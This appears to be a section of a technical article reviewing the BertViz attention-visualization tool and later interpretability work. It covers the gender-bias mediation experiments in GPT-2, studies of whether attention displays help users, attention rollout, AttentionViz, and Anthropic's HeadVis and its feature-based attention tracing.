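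The prompts for this experiment came from Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences for testing gender bias. The main results for GPT-2 small use 87 of 160 Winobias prompts, because the researchers removed those with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. The total effect averaged 0.25 on these 87 prompts and 0.12 on all 160, so the selection roughly doubled it. The largest GPT-2 model had a stronger effect, 1.05 on its own selected prompts and 0.66 on all of them.

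The indirect effect was concentrated in a few heads. When the researchers added heads one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the effect most, ten were enough to match the effect of changing all 144 together. The first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which lowered the total that the ten matched. The heads with the largest effects overlapped considerably between different sets of prompts, which makes it less likely that they resulted from one particular choice of prompts.

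In every GPT-2 model except the smallest, a compressed six-layer version, more of the total effect passed through attention than around it. The heads also acted largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects differed by at most 11.3% from the effect of changing them all at once.

One of the three most influential heads was layer 5, head 10, which attends directly to the person who fits the stereotype. Vig had already picked it out by eye in 2019 as a head that seemed to connect pronouns with people, which is good evidence that looking at attention can produce a correct hypothesis. But another of the three, layer 5, head 8, attends to the words after that person, such as "examined" in a sentence where a nurse examined someone. A user looking for lines from "she" to "nurse" would probably have missed it.

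Vig and colleagues ran a separate experiment on individual components of the tokens' vectors, which they also call neurons, though these are not the query and key components in the neuron view. In prompts such as "The nurse said that", they changed "nurse" to "man". The strongest effects came from the vectors at the input and after the first layer, rather than from the middle of the model. Changing about 4% of the components was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Unlike the heads, the components had a combined effect far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

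The findings on attention held for two other models that predict the next token, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed. In BERT-Large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method of scoring the continuations but not under another. The researchers suspected that the results differed because BERT has no single obvious way to score a continuation of several tokens.

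### Raising attention across the whole model

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tried a much broader intervention to test whether models would predict better if they attended more to function words, which they defined as articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks. They added a constant δ to the attention score of every function word before the softmax. With δ = 2, the highest value they tried, this multiplies a function word's weight relative to other kinds of token by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Its actual weight rises less because all the weights must sum to one. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

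Predictions did not reliably improve. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points on the researchers' measure.

The results for the two LLaMA models come from only two random seeds each, compared with ten for GPT-2 and five for OPT, so the harm to the larger LLaMA model may not replicate. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of their null results are for distances of 40 to 90. And because they added the same constant in every layer and head, a benefit in some heads could have cancelled out harm in others. The experiment is evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but it shows little about any one head. It is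 compatible with the gender bias results, where a few heads raised the effect and many others lowered it.

Dangal and Shakya's other argument against average attention is weaker. They gave the models four facts about invented names and tested whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Attention falls off faster with distance in LLaMA, so its worse recall is what one would expect if attention did matter, although Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Their argument gets better support from the fact that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though attention was much lower. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

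Another experiment in the same study suggests why more attention to function words might not help. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries hurt GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words. At 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for the random words. Dangal and Shakya's explanation is that a new comma gives the model another vector in which to gather information from the context, whereas a larger attention weight only draws more heavily on existing vectors. However, the random words went in at random positions, so comma placement may account for part of the difference.

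## Who uses BertViz, and what later tools changed

BertViz ranked twelfth on GitHub's daily list of trending repositories on 20 December 2018, four days after Vig created the repository, according to Star History's *jessevig/bertviz* page. Ecosyste.ms recorded 7,356 GitHub stars on 28 April 2025, Gitpedia had 8,073 on 1 June 2026, and Star History had about 8,200 on 20 September 2026, including ten from the previous week. A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user adds with one click, so the total reflects how many people have noticed BertViz rather than how many have run it.

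Citing the ACL paper doesn't necessarily mean using the tool either. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), for example, cites Vig for the observation that heads focused on the first token often do nothing useful.

Teachers have used BertViz since at least autumn 2020. That autumn, Protopapas covered all three views in *Interpretation Machine Learning Model for Text Data*, part of a Harvard data science course, and gave students a notebook for each. One slide describes attention as weighting input features "based on their importance to some task", an interpretation Jain and Wallace had disputed the year before. Packt's *Transformer visualization with BertViz*, a textbook section, works through a BERT example and warns that it uses "interpretable" and "explainable" loosely. Educative's *Transformer Visualization with BertViz*, an online lesson with very similar wording, says the tool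 was originally for BERT and GPT-3, although GPT-3 came out in 2020, more than a year after BertViz.

Vig's finding that a GPT-2 head contributes to gender bias began with BertViz. Yeh and colleagues modeled a display in AttentionViz on BertViz's head view and used it to confirm that a head in BERT attends to the next token.

### Do attention displays help people?

None of this shows that BertViz helped users understand a model better. Vig's ACL paper contains no user study, and the results of studies on other attention displays are mostly discouraging.

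*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested displays for models that answer questions about images. Participants saw an image and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Those who also saw a map of the model's attention were right 56.87% of the time, compared with 57.18% for those who did not. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the model could attend to that part and still answer incorrectly.

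In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested attention under more favorable conditions, using only tasks where attention weights agree well with other measures of a feature's importance. They asked whether showing people the weights increased their trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation even on these tasks. Higher trust is an imperfect goal, though, because a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust.

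In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts sorted research articles by study design, such as systematic reviews and randomized trials. The Transformer that assisted them was accurate, but they did not find its attention weights particularly helpful for explaining its predictions. How helpful they found the weights depended partly on how the weights were displayed, so this result may not apply to BertViz, which draws attention as lines.

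The most encouraging evidence comes from a teaching tool that covers much more than attention. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Transformer Explainer, a web page that runs GPT-2 in the browser and animates the path from the input text to the next token. They randomly assigned non-experts to this tool, a blog post or a video, and analyzed results from 90 people. The tool's users answered 73.3% of a seven-question quiz correctly, significantly more than either other group. On the questions about attention, their advantage was only marginal (p = 0.056, one-sided).

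The researchers also excluded 38 of the 128 participants for low engagement, so the result applies to people who used the material properly. People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, despite scoring significantly lower. Asking users whether BertViz helped them would therefore be a poor substitute for testing what they learned.

### How the number of weights grows

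BertViz is practical only for short texts. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer produces this many attention weights for $N$ tokens:

$$L \times H \times N^2$$

In a model that attends only backward, the mask sets $N(N-1)/2$ of the weights in each head to zero for an input of $N$ tokens. That is 45% of the weights for ten tokens and almost exactly half for a thousand. The table compares GPT-2 small with LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers of 24 heads.

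| Model | Tokens | All weights | Weights the mask leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 14,400 | 7,920 |
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 1,440,000 | 727,200 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 100 | 6,720,000 | 3,393,600 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1,000 | 672,000,000 | 336,336,000 |

The largest of these would take up about 2.7 gigabytes, at four bytes per weight, before BertViz drew anything. BertViz would then have to draw about half a million lines for a single head.

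The documentation on PyPI warns that long inputs can disconnect a Colab session and suggests filtering the layers with the `include_layers` option. For a 1,000-token text, keeping two of LLaMA-3.2-3B's 28 layers would cut the number of attention weights from 672 million to 48 million. Shortening the text to 100 tokens would cut the number more, by a factor of 100, but would also remove any behavior that depends on a long context.

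### What the attended vectors contain

BertViz shows which tokens an attention head attends to, but not what information those tokens' vectors hold. In *exBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) praised BertViz for making exploration fast, but argued that reading attention patterns without understanding the attended vectors can lead to faulty interpretations. Their tool, on which Vig gave feedback, also lets the user select a token and search an annotated text for the 50 tokens with the most similar vectors. It then counts those tokens' parts of speech and grammatical roles.

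Hoover and colleagues tried this on "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", replacing "escape" with BERT's mask token and searching *The Wizard of Oz* for matches. In an early layer, the mask's vector was most similar to those of punctuation marks and determiners, the most common kinds of token. Some of the matches at layer 5 were verbs, and by layer 6 the matches clearly indicated a verb. The mask's position never changed, so the difference came from information BERT had added to the vector.

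A search can also use the output of one or more heads. Hoover and colleagues searched from the word "of" using layer 2, head 0 of BERT-Base, which Vig had identified as a next-token head. In all 50 matches, the head attended to the following word. This supports Vig's observation, but exBERT had chosen all 50 for their similarity to a single example. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey of explanation methods, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues similarly criticize exBERT for showing statistics for a few neighbors of one token at a time, which reveal little about the model as a whole.

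A related problem is that a token's vector already contains information from other tokens by the second layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still recommends BertViz for drawing attention, warns that attention in a single layer is misleading for this reason. It describes a method called attention rollout, by Abnar and Zuidema, that estimates how much of each input token reaches a later layer. Rollout averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$, because each token also carries its old vector forward. It then multiplies the layers together:

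$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

Suppose the second of two tokens gives the first an average weight of 0.6 in both layers of a two-layer model, so the adjusted weight is 0.3 in each. After both layers, the first token's share in the second is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which neither layer's lines would show. But rollout loses the differences between heads, and it still ignores the value vectors.

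### Many inputs at once

AttentionViz, which Yeh and colleagues released in 2023, lets users examine attention across many sentences at once instead of one at a time. For each head, it plots the query and key vectors of every token in about 200 sentences as points on one chart. Ideally, a query lies close to the keys it attends to.

This is much more compact than drawing lines. A typical dataset has about 10,000 points per head, two for each of 5,000 tokens. If the 200 sentences had 25 tokens each, their attention tables would contain 125,000 weights per head.

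Attention depends on dot products rather than distances, so Yeh and colleagues had to adjust the vectors first. Besides shifting the keys, they multiplied a head's queries by a number $c$ and divided its keys by $c$, which leaves the dot products unchanged. They chose $c$ to make distance correspond to attention as closely as possible. On Wikipedia sentences, the average correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a larger dot product.

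The charts made some kinds of head easy to recognize. Several heads in BERT's layer 3 formed spirals, with tokens from the start of a sentence on the outside and later ones toward the center. Yeh and colleagues opened one of these, head 9, in the display based on BertViz and saw that it attended to the next token. In GPT-2, they found that many heads had long key vectors and short query vectors, or the reverse. None of the experts they consulted could explain this. They also applied the tool to a vision model, where one head matched patches by hue and another by brightness.

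Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building their tool. Afterward, they interviewed two of the five again, along with two new people. Several interviewees valued the overview of all heads most. Every expert in the second round was surprised that so much of GPT-2's attention goes to the first token, a pattern Vig and Belinkov had measured four years earlier.

The experts also had doubts. One asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?", because reducing 64-component vectors to two or three dimensions distorts the distances between them. Another worried that showing every head might overwhelm users. The researchers had demonstrated the tool and presented some of their own findings before asking for comments, so the interviews are better evidence of what the experts wanted than of what they could discover with the tool.

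### Why a head attends where it does

Vig built the neuron view to explain where attention weights come from, but individual query and key components have no fixed meaning. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which describes a method for breaking attention scores into more meaningful parts. They first train a second network to rewrite each token's vector as a sum of a few "features". These are learned directions that researchers label by looking at the texts in which they are active, such as texts about bananas.

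If the attending token has features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the attended token has features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score before the softmax is approximately:

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(f_i^{\top} W g_j\right)$$

$W$ combines the head's query and key matrices into one, so rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change it. The full formula also has terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. Suppose a "yellow" feature has strength 2, a "banana" feature has strength 3, and the head's matrix gives the pair a value of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, or subtracts 3 in a head where the value is −0.5.

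In one case study, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answered "No". Different heads carried information from "banana" in the two cases. In what the researchers called concordance heads, the yellow and banana features raised the attention score, while red and banana lowered it; in discordance heads, these effects were reversed. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's color and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

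Kamath and colleagues tested this account on the yellow prompt by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also behaved differently for true and false sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

BertViz could not have drawn these heads without Claude's attention weights, which Anthropic does not publish. With those weights, it would have drawn a line from the color to "banana" for both prompts, in different heads. Neither picture would have shown that one head responds to agreement and the other to disagreement.

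The method explains the score for one pair of tokens, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and the researchers had no automatic way to find which of those mattered most. They also demonstrated the method on individual prompts, without reporting how often it gives a clear result.

### HeadVis and the word "a"

Anthropic's HeadVis, released in May 2026, combines this analysis with a search over a broad sample of text. The user starts from a chart of all the heads, picks one with an unusual score on some measure, and reads passages in which it attends strongly. For any pair of tokens, HeadVis can list the features that drew the head's attention and the features the head passed along. The second list covers what Vig had hoped to show by displaying value vectors.

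In one case study, Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seemed to link places and people. But in one passage, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", had an attention weight of 0.87 on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In another, the basketball team name "Knicks" attended to Jason Kidd but "Nets" did not, although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

The second example suggested that the head picks out things that do not belong together. To test this, the researchers generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one did not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

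That left the attention from "Ivory" to "a" to explain. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and the feature analysis showed that the vector at "a" contained a Zambian feature. An earlier head had put it there by attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. So "Ivory" was attending to information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

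In BertViz, the line from "Ivory" to "a" would look like noise, or like null attention to an unimportant word. A patient user might find the earlier line from "a" to "chikumbuso" in another head, but would have no reason to connect the two.

The explanation is incomplete. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with each of 51 other African countries, the median weight on "a" was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but less than a third of the original. A mismatch between countries therefore accounts for only part of the original weight. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

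HeadVis also takes far more work to set up than BertViz, which installs with one command. Anthropic released the code for the display and a hosted demonstration, which includes Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B. To study another model, users have to write the software that computes the attention patterns and features. The public version also doesn't let users type in new sentences or rank all the heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, both of which the researchers did in this case.
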